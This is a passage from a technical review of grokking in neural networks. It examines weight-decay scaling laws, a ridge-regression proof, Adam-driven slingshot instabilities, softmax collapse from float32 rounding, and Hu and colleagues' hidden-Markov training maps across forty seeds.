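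The rate at which V shrinks is also less settled than the law suggests. Weight decay alone would give a rate of 2ηλ, because squaring a weight doubles the rate at which it decays. The original paper measured 1.41ηλ, about 30% slower, but took this as a sign that AdamW speeds up the shrinking. The later paper measured only 24% of 2ηλ. Part of the discrepancy between the papers probably comes from how they fit the curve. The original allows V to level off at a floor, while the later one fits a straight line to log V, which gives a lower rate if the curve is already flattening.

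The mechanism can operate only if the network memorises first. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, plain gradient descent never fitted the training data, because weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero. AdamW fitted the data with every seed, because it rescales small gradients into steps large enough to counteract the decay. But only three of ten seeds generalised with AdamW at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5. Most of Kataria's networks generalised at λ = 3, so the upper limit on λ, like the lower one, depends on the network.

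### Why the exponents differ

If the logarithm in the norm-separation law stayed constant, the delay would be proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the exponents of η and λ would both be −1. The measured exponents are scattered around −1. The table's exponents for the norm-separation paper are calculated from the average grokking times the paper reports at the two ends of each range.

| | Network | Learning rates | Exponent of η | Exponent of λ |
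|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | Two hidden layers | 0.001–0.03 | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation paper | One-layer transformer | 0.0001–0.002 | −1.6 | −0.78 |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage paper | One-layer transformer | 0.0001–0.002 | −1.02 | −1.26 |

The law and Kataria's formula disagree partly because the law describes the delay, while the formula describes the grokking time, which includes the time needed to fit the training data. In the norm-separation paper, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the grokking time from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six rather than the ten that the law predicts for the delay. But the fitting time got longer over the same range, and other figures in the paper imply that the delay itself fell from about 12,100 steps to 1,000. That gives an exponent of −1.1, close to the prediction. Including the fitting time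 must also bring Kataria's exponents closer to zero, particularly among runs that grokked within a few hundred steps.

Kataria's fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by the limit. Most of these had low weight decay, where delays are longest, so the fit omits the slowest runs and this also makes it understate the importance of weight decay.

The effect of the learning rate probably depends on the range tested. In the norm-separation paper, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 made the grokking time 119 times as long, far more than the predicted 20. The paper nevertheless reports support for the law, because a straight line fitted the times against 1/η with an R² of 0.92. That line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps and gives a negative grokking time at the highest learning rate, so the good fit is weak evidence that grokking time is proportional to 1/η. Kataria used mostly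 higher learning rates and found a much weaker effect. A possible reason is that AdamW keeps making sizeable updates after the network has fitted its data, and these hold the weights above a minimum size that grows with the learning rate. A higher η would then make the weights shrink faster but stop at a larger size.

The optimiser can also change how fast the weights shrink. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) compared AdamW's form of weight decay with the older form, which makes the shrinking part of the gradient. The optimiser used momentum, so each gradient influenced many later steps. At a momentum of 0.95, the older form shrank the weights about 20 times as fast as AdamW's form with the same η and λ. Two experiments with the same nominal weight decay can therefore have very different delays.

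Even if the delay fit 1/(ηλ) perfectly, that would not identify the cause of grokking. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), weight decay sets the speed at which a network learns new features, which gives a waiting time of 1/λ. But *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models whose features never change follow the same scaling.

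### A proof in ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression. Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Under gradient descent, this penalty is equivalent to weight decay. The model has more features (m) than training examples (n), starts from random weights, and learns from answers that some set of weights reproduces exactly.

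The proof splits the weights into a part that the training data constrain and a part that they don't. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the data constrain only 100 directions in the space of weights. Moving the weights along any of the other 900 directions changes no prediction on the training set, so the gradient of the error is zero in those directions. The random starting values there affect predictions on new examples until weight decay removes them.

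The timing is easiest to see when the right answer is always zero. In the directions that the data constrain, each step multiplies the weights by at most 1 − ηs/n − ηλ, where s measures how strongly the data constrain the least constrained of these directions. In the other directions, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. If λ is much smaller than s/n, the training error vanishes quickly while the test error stays high for a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Xu and colleagues extend the argument to any correct answer that the model can represent, with an upper bound on the fitting time and a lower bound on the generalisation time. They also prove that the test error eventually becomes small, given enough examples.

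For one of the experimental set-ups (n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, weight decay λ = 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01), the bounds imply that the model fits the training data within roughly 1,500 steps but needs at least 12,000 to generalise. Cutting the weight decay to 0.00001 raises the minimum for generalising to 120,000 steps and leaves the bound for fitting unchanged.

| Change | Fitting time | Generalisation time |
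|---|---|---|
| Lower weight decay | Unchanged, if weight decay is already small | Rises as 1/λ |
| Lower learning rate | Rises as 1/η | Rises as 1/η |
| Fewer examples | Falls | Changes little |
| More features | Changes little | Changes little |
| Larger initial weights | Rises logarithmically | Rises logarithmically, but by more |

In ridge regression, fewer training examples lengthen the delay mainly because the model fits them sooner, whereas on modular arithmetic they make the model generalise later, as Kataria's exponent of −2.04 shows. So although ridge regression reproduces the role of weight decay, it can't explain why the amount of data matters so much on modular arithmetic.

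The zero-answer case also shows that a delay can occur without an abrupt change or much variation between seeds. The test error falls by the same proportion at every step, halving about every 3,500 steps at λ = 0.0001, and it falls no faster when it crosses the threshold of 0.01 at about step 22,500. The curve looks abrupt mainly because plots of grokking usually put training steps on a logarithmic axis. Changing the seed should shift the generalisation time by only about 1%, because the total size of 900 random starting weights varies little between seeds.

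Xu and colleagues found that in a small nonlinear network with both layers trained, the delay depends on training settings in similar ways, but only when the task is to output zero. Their proof also requires error-free training answers, and they leave noisy answers as an open problem. The proof shows that weight decay and a long delay are enough to produce the classic pair of training and test curves without the network discovering a hidden rule, but it does not show that transformers grok for this reason.

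### When the right feature is not enough

In ridge regression, the delay ends when weight decay has removed the useless weights. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model in which more weight decay lengthens the delay instead. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a very weak core feature whose sign always matches the label, and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The model multiplies each nuisance feature by a single weight and the core feature by a product of two weights, which starts small and grows slowly.

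With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, chance correlations between the noise and the labels are enough to fit most of the training set almost at once. The core feature then gradually takes over. Let c be its contribution to the output, which starts near 0 and ends at 1 without weight decay. As c grows, there is less left for the noise to fit, and the overall size of the nuisance weights falls to about 3(1 − c). Test accuracy depends on the ratio of the two:

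test accuracy = Φ(c / 3(1 − c))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the model has learned half of the core contribution (c = 0.5), its test accuracy is still only 63%. To reach 95%, c has to rise to 0.83.

This part of the delay is statistical, because the model already uses the right feature but the noise it has fitted still makes many of its answers wrong. The problem gets worse as the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples. With 395 nuisance features, the factor of 3 in the formula becomes 9, half of the core contribution gives a test accuracy of 54%, and c has to reach 0.94. With more nuisance features than examples and no weight decay, the noise fits the training labels completely, leaving no error to train the core feature, and test accuracy stays at chance.

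Grokking does not require weight decay here, because the growth of the core feature is enough to drive the nuisance weights down. Weight decay slows and limits that growth. When the core feature has a strength of 0.01 relative to the noise, a weight decay of 0.0001 stops c at 0.9 and lengthens the wait for 95% accuracy by about a quarter if c starts at 0.01. With weight decay above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95%.

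Weight decay has opposite effects in these two models because the obstacles to generalisation differ. In ridge regression, the harmful weights lie in directions orthogonal to the training data, so only weight decay can remove them. In Gning and Dohmatob's model with fewer nuisance features than examples, minimising the training error removes the harmful weights, and weight decay slows the growth of the weight that most needs to grow.

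## How unstable optimisation can trigger or block generalisation

Weight decay can't explain every case of grokking, because some networks generalise late without it, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its training data, and training can then go wrong in two ways. The optimiser may suddenly make a very large update, which raises the training loss and sometimes test accuracy too. Or rounding error may wipe out the training signal, so that learning stops. Researchers established only in 2026 that both problems start in the same line of arithmetic.

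### How Adam turns a small gradient into a large step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the weight's current gradient, each step computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then changes the weight by −η × m / (√v + ε). The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last 10 gradients, and √v reflects the typical size of the last 1,000.

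If the gradient stays constant, m equals g and √v equals its size, so the weight moves by η per step whether the gradient is 1 or 0.0001. When the gradient grows quickly, the steps become larger than η because v changes more slowly than m. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.000001 for a long time and jumps to 0.001. On the first step, m rises to about 0.0001 but √v only reaches 0.00003, so the weight moves by 3.2η. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the steps keep growing until the twelfth update, when they reach about 6.6η, and then shrink as v catches up. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would move the weight by 0.001η per step.

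The contrast is often sharper than this. During a quiet period, a weight barely moves because gradients of opposite sign cancel out in m, or because the gradients fall below ε. Thousands of weights can then take full-size steps at once.

### The slingshot experiments

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found that late training with Adam can go through repeated cycles of growth and instability. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the division table modulo 97, without weight decay. The model fitted the training data by about step 300, but its validation accuracy only began to rise after step 100,000.

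In each cycle, the last layer's weights first grew rapidly while the loss stayed close to zero and the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, and the network got some training examples wrong again. The features changed quickly, the last layer's weights stopped growing, and validation accuracy typically jumped. Thilak and colleagues named the cycle a slingshot, and found both slingshots and eventual generalisation on all 18 arithmetic datasets they tried. They wrote that without weight decay or other regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

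To test the link, they varied ε. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier generalisation. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its updates, produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps.

These comparisons are less decisive than they look. Raising ε prevents spikes, but it also shrinks every update whose gradient is smaller than ε. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, raising ε from its default to 10⁻⁵ cuts the step from η/2 to η/1,000, which alone could stop learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that a large ε did stop learning in some runs. They also found a similar problem with plain gradient descent, whose updates become so small late in training that adding them to the weights changes nothing.

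Control experiments by Thilak and colleagues further weaken the link between instability and generalisation. With weight decay, the network reached similar accuracy much sooner and without clear slingshots. Fixing the size of the last layer's weights and inputs also gave stable training and nearly perfect validation accuracy on division and multiplication, though some instability returned very late on subtraction. This second control is a clearer test, because the loss still fluctuated under weight decay, according to the paper's appendix. Thilak and colleagues concluded that preventing uncontrolled weight growth may matter most, and that slingshots are an inefficient way to do it.

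They admitted that they had no satisfactory theory of what causes the spikes, but guessed that the weights grow until the loss surface is too sharply curved for Adam's steps.

### When rounding stops learning

Prieto and colleagues asked why networks without weight decay so often fail to generalise at all. They attribute the failure to softmax, the standard formula for converting scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. To avoid overflow, software first subtracts the largest score from every score. If the correct answer has the largest score, it then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and a wrong answer whose score is lower by d contributes e^(−d).

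Networks usually do this calculation in float32, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next float32 number above 1 is larger by 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012. Prieto and colleagues take this gap as the limit: if a wrong answer contributes less, adding it to 1 gives 1. The correct score must therefore lead by

23 × ln 2 ≈ 16

before the wrong answers vanish from the sum. Computers round to the nearest number, so a contribution of more than half the gap still counts, and the exact cutoff is 24 × ln 2, or 16.6. That is the figure in Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, who measure the lead over all the wrong answers combined. With 112 equally unlikely wrong answers, the correct score would have to lead each of them by about 21. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the cutoff is only 5.5, which a network passes when it is 99.6% sure of an answer.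 In float64 it is 36.7.

Past the cutoff, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, so the loss on that example is exactly 0. The gradient for the correct score is that probability minus 1, so it is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The true loss at a lead of 16.6 is only 0.00000006, but rounding it to 0 matters because a network that groks has to keep learning after it has fitted its training data, when only losses this small remain to learn from.

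They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and recorded the share of collapsed examples at every epoch. With 60% or 70% of the addition table as training data, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. With 40%, collapse came before any progress on the test set, even in float64, so on an ordinary accuracy plot the network looks as if it has simply memorised the training data.

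Prieto and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by removing the gradient for the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalising. Its progress stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that losing this gradient is enough to block generalisation, whatever else may happen in a collapsed network.

### Why the scores grow, and how to stop them

A network that already gets every training example right can reduce its loss without learning anything new, by multiplying all its scores by the same number. If there are two possible answers and the correct one scores 5 higher, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling both scores cuts the loss to 0.000045 without changing the answer. In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the scores in this way. For instance, making all the weights of a three-layer network without bias terms 1% larger makes its scores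 3% larger. Prieto and colleagues found that, once a network had fitted its data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

They tested two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

If the correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −10, their contributions under softmax differ by a factor of nearly 500 million, so float32 loses the smaller one when adding them. Under StableMax the contributions are 11 and 1/11, a factor of 121. Changing only softmax to StableMax allowed networks that had only memorised to generalise on three standard tasks without weight decay, though still after a delay.

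The weights grew substantially while these networks generalised. This means the norm-separation law of Truong and colleagues, in which the delay before generalisation is the time the weights take to shrink, can't apply to every case of grokking.

Prieto and colleagues' second remedy is an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

For a network with two weights, θ = (3, 4), and a gradient of (−1, −2), the part of the gradient along the weights is (−1.32, −1.76). Removing it leaves (0.32, −0.24), which is at right angles to θ, so a small step along it changes the direction of the weights but hardly changes their size. With this orthogonal-gradient optimiser, networks fitted the training data and generalised at almost the same time, and a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In a separate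 comparison on modular addition, the optimiser also beat the best weight decay setting Prieto and colleagues found.

Changing how the numbers were encoded also removed the delay in modular addition, so the delay does not depend on the arithmetic alone. Modular arithmetic experiments usually give the network each number as a string of 113 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes individual pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together, with the ordinary softmax and no weight decay.

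StableMax preserves the training signal but doesn't stop the scores from growing, and the network generalises late. The orthogonal optimiser prevents this growth, and the network generalises promptly. These results suggest that rounding determines whether a network without weight decay generalises, and that the growth of the scores determines how long it takes. The claim about timing needs more support, because an optimiser that controls the size of the weights changes more than the scores.

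*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separated the effect of large weights from the effect of large scores. The experiments again held the overall size of the weights fixed. On addition modulo 59, weights 15% larger than normal raised the grokking time from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the network's scores by a constant before computing the loss. Returning the scores to their original scale recovered 83% of the lost time, and 89% on addition modulo 97. The constant had almost no effect on how long the networks took to fit their training data, so it wasn't just speeding up training in general. With this loss, large weights delay grokking mostly because they produce large scores. With squared error, where the target fixes the scale of the scores, larger weights still caused a smaller delay, which Truong leaves unexplained.

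Both remedies are mainly useful for finding out what causes the delay, and neither is a general improvement. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, Prieto and colleagues measured 69.3% accuracy with the ordinary loss, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with the orthogonal optimiser. StableMax did even worse on a language-modelling task.

### Where the spikes come from

Prieto and colleagues suspected that softmax collapse might also cause slingshots, but left the question open. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the spikes to the effects of rounding. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who mapped the four outcomes of training.

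Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99999998 and two wrong answers 0.00000001 each. In units of 10⁻⁸, the exact gradients for the three scores are −2, 1 and 1. These add up to zero, so training raises the correct score by as much as it lowers the other two combined. After softmax collapse, the gradients are 0, 1 and 1. Training still lowers the wrong scores but no longer raises the correct one, so the average score starts to drift downward.

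That drift feeds on itself. The last layer has one row of weights for each answer, and multiplies each row by the network's features to get a score. Let W be the average of the K rows, μ the average feature vector and r the total probability left on wrong answers. Under plain gradient descent, Liu and colleagues show that

W ← W − (ηr/K)μ

μ ← μ − ηrW

Each step subtracts a small multiple of each vector from the other, so they come to point in opposite directions. From then on, the subtraction makes both vectors grow exponentially, by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

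Without Adam, this loop would be far too slow to matter. With η = 0.001, r = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 97 possible answers, the vectors would grow by about one part in 200 billion per step. But when gradients are tiny, Adam can multiply the effective learning rate by up to 1/ε, or 100 million. At that limit, the vectors double in about 1,400 steps. Liu and colleagues checked this by switching to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss had reached zero. The spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam, although the network never recovered from it.

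The inflation moves some examples more than others. For a few, it eventually brings the correct score's lead back below the cutoff, and their gradients suddenly return. Liu and colleagues estimate that the typical gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Both values are tiny, but Adam has adapted its step size to the first. With η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the formula gives a step of 0.0004. In their experiments, updates to the last layer clustered around ±0.0004 at the spike, about 40 times their average size beforehand. The loss returned to the level of random guessing.

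This agreement mostly confirms the role of Adam, because with these settings any gradient much larger than its predecessors produces a step of about 0.00045, whatever its cause. The evidence for rounding comes from interventions. The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues computed only the loss in float64 and left the weights in float32. They also disappeared when the researchers subtracted the gradients' average from each one, so that the gradients added up to zero.

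Another experiment tested the older idea that sharp curvature causes the spikes. A narrow network spiked both early and late in float32, but only early in float64. Curvature can therefore cause instability, but rounding causes the late spikes.

The random seed made little difference to whether spikes occurred. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Liu and colleagues trained four types of network with five seeds each, and all 20 runs spiked. A fifth type, ResNet18, did not spike, apparently because its r fell too quickly for the loop to build up. Small batches also prevented spikes in an image network. About half of all examples had collapsed, but some in each batch still had normal gradients, which kept Adam's averages up to date. The mechanism does not apply as clearly to language models. In a model with 110 million parameters, about 3% of tokens had a loss of exactly zero, but computing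 the loss in float64 made the scores grow faster.

### Accuracy without the spikes

In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, test accuracy jumped at every spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes move the network from its current solution to one that generalises better. However, learning nearly stops between spikes, so accuracy could hardly have risen at any other time, and they don't report test accuracy for the runs in which they removed the spikes. The jumps show that a spike can restart learning that rounding has stopped, but not that a network does better with spikes than with uninterrupted learning.

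Barron and colleagues rewrote the gradient for the correct score from 1/(1 + x) − 1 to the mathematically equal −x/(1 + x), where x is the combined contribution of the wrong answers. For x = 10⁻⁸, float32 computes the first as 0 and the second as −10⁻⁸. The change removed softmax collapse without altering the loss function or the number format, and the slingshots disappeared.

They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31 for 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1 and three to five seeds per setting. The table shows average test accuracy in float32.

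| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Corrected by Barron and colleagues | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Gradients forced to add up to zero | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

At the default ε, all five seeds grokked earlier with the corrected loss than with the standard loss. The standard deviation of final accuracy also fell from 5.4 percentage points to zero. Some of the spread with the standard loss may come from when accuracy was measured, since a run that has just had a spike will score badly.

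The third row shows that removing the spikes is not enough. Subtracting the average restores the zero sum, but with 31 possible answers, the correct score receives only about 3% of the gradient it should have. Training is then smooth, but the network gets half of the test questions wrong at small values of ε.

Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸ is slightly too small to keep training below the float32 cutoff. With weight decay, the lead of the correct score stops growing when Adam's push on the weights balances the decay. That push weakens once the gradients fall below ε, and the gradients shrink as e^(−lead), so Barron and colleagues predict that the lead settles near ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, just past the cutoff of 16.6. For ε = 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, so training settles before reaching the cutoff.

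Without weight decay, a spike did far more damage. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, a network with the standard loss and one with the corrected loss learned equally well until both reached about 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, the standard-loss network hit the cutoff, and a spike cut its accuracy to 23%. The corrected-loss network's accuracy rose to 85%. Barron and colleagues used an ε of 10⁻¹⁶ here, which lets Adam take full-size steps on far smaller gradients than the default does, so this spike may have been unusually severe.

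Barron and colleagues suggest why spikes seemed to help Thilak and colleagues' networks. Those networks normalised the inputs to the last layer, so larger weights in earlier layers didn't change the scores but did make each update smaller relative to the weights. A spike enlarges the weights, so it would act like an accidental cut in the learning rate. Barron and colleagues give no accuracies for this case with and without spikes. Liu and colleagues turned this normalisation off in their main transformer runs on modular division, so the explanation may not cover their results.

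### How much of grokking this explains

Instability is not the general cause of grokking. The networks trained with Barron and colleagues' corrected loss still grokked under weight decay, without spikes, and so did networks trained with the standard loss in float64. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers also grokked without slingshots. Some shallow networks grok with squared error, which involves no softmax, and so does Xu and colleagues' ridge regression model under plain gradient descent.

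The case for instability is much stronger when there is no weight decay. Softmax collapse explains why many networks trained this way stay at chance on the test set, and slingshots can let them escape, though this can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Power and colleagues' million-step run may well have escaped this way, since Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in a very similar set-up. If so, 32-bit arithmetic largely caused the run's extreme delay, which is therefore weak evidence of how hard modular division is to learn.

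Repeating that run with the corrected loss, the same seeds and the default ε would settle the question. If the network generalised promptly, that would mean rounding had caused most of the delay. If it never generalised, the spikes must have helped in a way that ordinary training could not.

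## Forty runs with and without stabilised training

Networks trained with weight decay can grok without slingshots, but when they grok still varies with the seed. If the task causes that variation, it should persist when the training setup changes. Hu and colleagues ran an early direct test of this in 2023. They trained a transformer on modular addition with 40 seeds, then made its training more stable and ran 40 seeds again. They also made an image classifier's training less stable by removing two components that normally stabilise it.

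### Turning a training run into a map

A network has too many weights to compare directly across 40 runs. Hu and colleagues therefore reduced each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, to 14 statistics. Nine describe the size and spread of the weights and biases (the constants a network adds at each layer). These include the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other five describe what the weight matrices do to their inputs, such as the most they can stretch a vector. None of the 14 uses the loss or accuracy.

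Hu and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences of statistics. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Fitting it means finding the typical values and transition chances that make the recorded sequences most likely. They chose the number of states using a held-out fifth of the runs and a score that penalises extra complexity, which gave six states for modular addition.

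The result is a training map, a diagram with a point for each state and an arrow for each move that at least one run made. The map is a simple chain if every run passes through the same states in the same order, and it has forks if runs take different routes.

To find out which states go with slow learning, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of its checkpoints that each run spent in each state, and used linear regression to predict convergence time from these shares. They call a state a detour if it meets two conditions:

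- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- Its regression coefficient is positive, so that more time in the state goes with later convergence.

The first version of the paper, from August 2023, required only that some runs skip a state for it to count as optional. Under that rule, a run that got stuck early and never converged could make every later state look optional.

The states are a summary of the runs, and their number depends on which statistics the model is given. When Hu and colleagues gave it only the L2 norm, it needed 15 states to describe the same modular addition runs. The 14 statistics leave out the embedding, the table of learned vectors for the input numbers, where much of the network's sine and cosine representation develops.

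### Three routes through modular addition

Hu and colleagues used the transformer, training data, learning rate and weight decay from Nanda and colleagues' experiment on addition modulo 113, but trained on batches of 2,048 examples instead of full batches. They counted a run as converged when its validation accuracy passed 90%. All 40 runs started in state 1, where they memorised the training data, and reached low loss in state 3. The runs left state 1 in three ways.

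| First move | Runs | Mean convergence epoch | Difference in L2 norm between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to 3 | 2 | 1,810 ± 71.5 | −1.68 |
| State 1 to 2 | 34 | 2,950 ± 104 | −0.59 |
| State 1 to 5 | 4 | 5,450 ± 313 | −2.08 |

The slowest group took three times as long as the fastest. This is good evidence that the seeds led to different kinds of run, because the model grouped the runs using only their weights. The paper does not define the margins in its table, and the share of the variation that the groups explain depends on what they are. If they are standard deviations, the first move accounts for 97% of the variance in convergence time, and the overall spread is 26% of the mean. If they are standard errors, these values are 65% and 32%. Either way, the spread is larger than the 8–20% in the experiments described earlier, mainly because of the four slowest runs, which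 a study with five seeds would probably have missed.

Hu and colleagues conclude that networks generalise soonest after a "just-right" drop in the L2 norm. The last column, in standard deviations, suggests that the norm fell too little in most runs and too far in the slowest four. But each number is the difference between the typical values of two states. Every run eventually reached low loss in state 3, and the fastest runs went straight there, so their drop is "right" partly because it is the drop from the starting state to the successful one. Hu and colleagues also standardised the statistics separately for each run, so a larger drop in the table is large compared with that run's own variation and need not mean that the weights ended up smaller.

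The regression, which predicted convergence time from the share of time spent in each state, is weaker evidence than its R² of 0.977 suggests. A run that converges on entering state 3 has, by definition, spent all its time until then in states 1, 2 and 5. If convergence time is measured as a fraction of the whole run, it equals the sum of those three shares, so their coefficients should be 1 and the rest 0. The actual coefficients were 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, and between −0.20 and 0.18 for the others, so the regression may mostly have recovered this identity. Hu and colleagues did not present the regression as a forecast.

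The word "detour" can also mislead, because 34 of the 40 runs went first to state 2, which counts as a detour. On sparse parity, with 3 relevant bits among 40 and a fixed training set of 1,000 examples, 39 runs took the detour and one avoided it, according to the first version of the paper. The L2 norm rose slightly on the detour and fell on the direct route, but a single direct run is weak evidence about what makes a run fast.

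### Swapping the stability

Image classifiers, by contrast, followed the same chain of states in every run. Hu and colleagues found this in 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, trained to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. They found it again in 40 runs of a simpler network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

This contrast could come from the many differences between photographs and arithmetic, but the image classifier also had components that the arithmetic network lacked. Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so that signals and gradients can bypass the block. Transformers usually use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, rescaling the features of one example at a time, but Nanda and colleagues had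 removed it from their network.

For the first swap, Hu and colleagues put layer normalisation back into the modular addition network and reduced the batch size. The network converged around 30 times faster, and the map became a chain of three states. For the second, they removed batch normalisation and residual connections from ResNet18, and its map developed a fork. Twenty-nine runs moved from the initial state to a state associated with fast learning and converged after 3,530 steps on average. Twelve moved to a state associated with slow learning and took 7,260 steps on average, with a much wider spread. The counts add up to more than 40 because a run could return to the initial state and then make the other move.

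Hu and colleagues measured how much the routes differed by comparing every pair of runs on the share of time spent in each state. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If one run splits its time 60:40 between two neighbouring states and another splits it 50:50, a tenth of the time has to move by one state, so the distance is 0.1. The average over all pairs is the trajectory dissimilarity. The first and published versions of the paper give the same values.

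| Task | Training recipe | Forks in the map | Trajectory dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Original | Yes | 0.496 |
| Modular addition | Layer normalisation and smaller batches | No | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | No | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 | No batch normalisation or residual connections | Yes | 0.806 |

The image experiment shows that changing the architecture can create variation between seeds. It doesn't show that this change causes grokking, because the slow runs stalled at the start of training, and Hu and colleagues do not report that these runs fitted the training data long before generalising. The modified networks were also less accurate, so Hu and colleagues, who set the convergence threshold slightly below the best accuracy for each recipe, had to lower it from 60% to 40%.

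### How much the stabilised runs prove

The paper describes the modular addition swap inconsistently. The main text and a figure caption both include layer normalisation, but the main text pairs it with a smaller batch size and the caption with a lower learning rate. The appendix matches the main text, with layer normalisation restored, the batch size reduced from 2,048 to 256, and the learning rate unchanged at 0.001. The caption is therefore probably wrong in both versions of the paper.

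The batch size complicates the thirtyfold speed-up. With 3,831 training examples, batches of 2,048 give two updates per epoch, and batches of 256 give 15. Hu and colleagues don't say whether "30 times faster" counts epochs or updates, but they report the original convergence times in epochs. If the comparison is also in epochs, the stabilised network needed only about a quarter as many updates as the original:

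30 × 2/15 = 4

Much of the speed-up would then come from making more updates in each epoch. AdamW also shrinks the weights at every update, so training with smaller batches applied 7.5 times as much weight decay per epoch, even though the weight decay setting stayed at 1. If "30 times faster" refers to updates rather than epochs, the original average of about 3,140 epochs would have fallen to 14.

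Because both settings changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) later varied layer normalisation alone in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, and found that it can speed up or hold back generalisation, depending on its position in the transformer.

The fall in trajectory dissimilarity is also hard to interpret, because the measure can fall when all runs speed up, even if the seeds differ as much as ever in relative terms. If every run became 30 times faster, the slowest still took three times as long as the fastest, and training continued for as many epochs as before, all runs would spend nearly all their time in the states after convergence. Their time shares would then look very similar, and the dissimilarity would fall roughly thirtyfold, to about 0.017. The measured value fell only thirteenfold.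 The two measured values also come from separately fitted maps with six and three states, and the paper doesn't specify the distance between states that the measure requires.

The disappearance of the forks is better evidence that runs with different seeds became more alike, though a map with only three states can have fewer forks. A clearer test would compare the standard deviation of convergence time, as a percentage of the mean, before and after the change. Hu and colleagues plot the convergence times but do not report this figure. The evidence is more direct for the image classifier, because removing the stabilising components split the runs into two groups, one of which took twice as long to converge as the other.

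Despite these problems, the modular addition experiment supports the conclusion that the task alone can't determine the routes or the convergence time, since both changed greatly while the task stayed the same. This holds whichever of the two settings caused the changes.

The task may still matter. The first version of the paper concluded that both the data and the training choices cause grokking. The published version goes further and attributes the difference in seed sensitivity between arithmetic and images to architecture and hyperparameters. Both versions report the same main experiments and dissimilarities, which fit the earlier conclusion better. To separate the effect of the task from that of architecture and hyperparameters, researchers would need to train the same networks with the same settings on both arithmetic and images.

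Stabilisation greatly shortened the delay between memorisation and generalisation but did not eliminate it. In the three-state map, the network still memorised the training data in the first state and generalised in the second. Hu and colleagues did not measure abruptness separately, so the rise in accuracy may well have stayed short and steep.

### Did a smoother landscape help?

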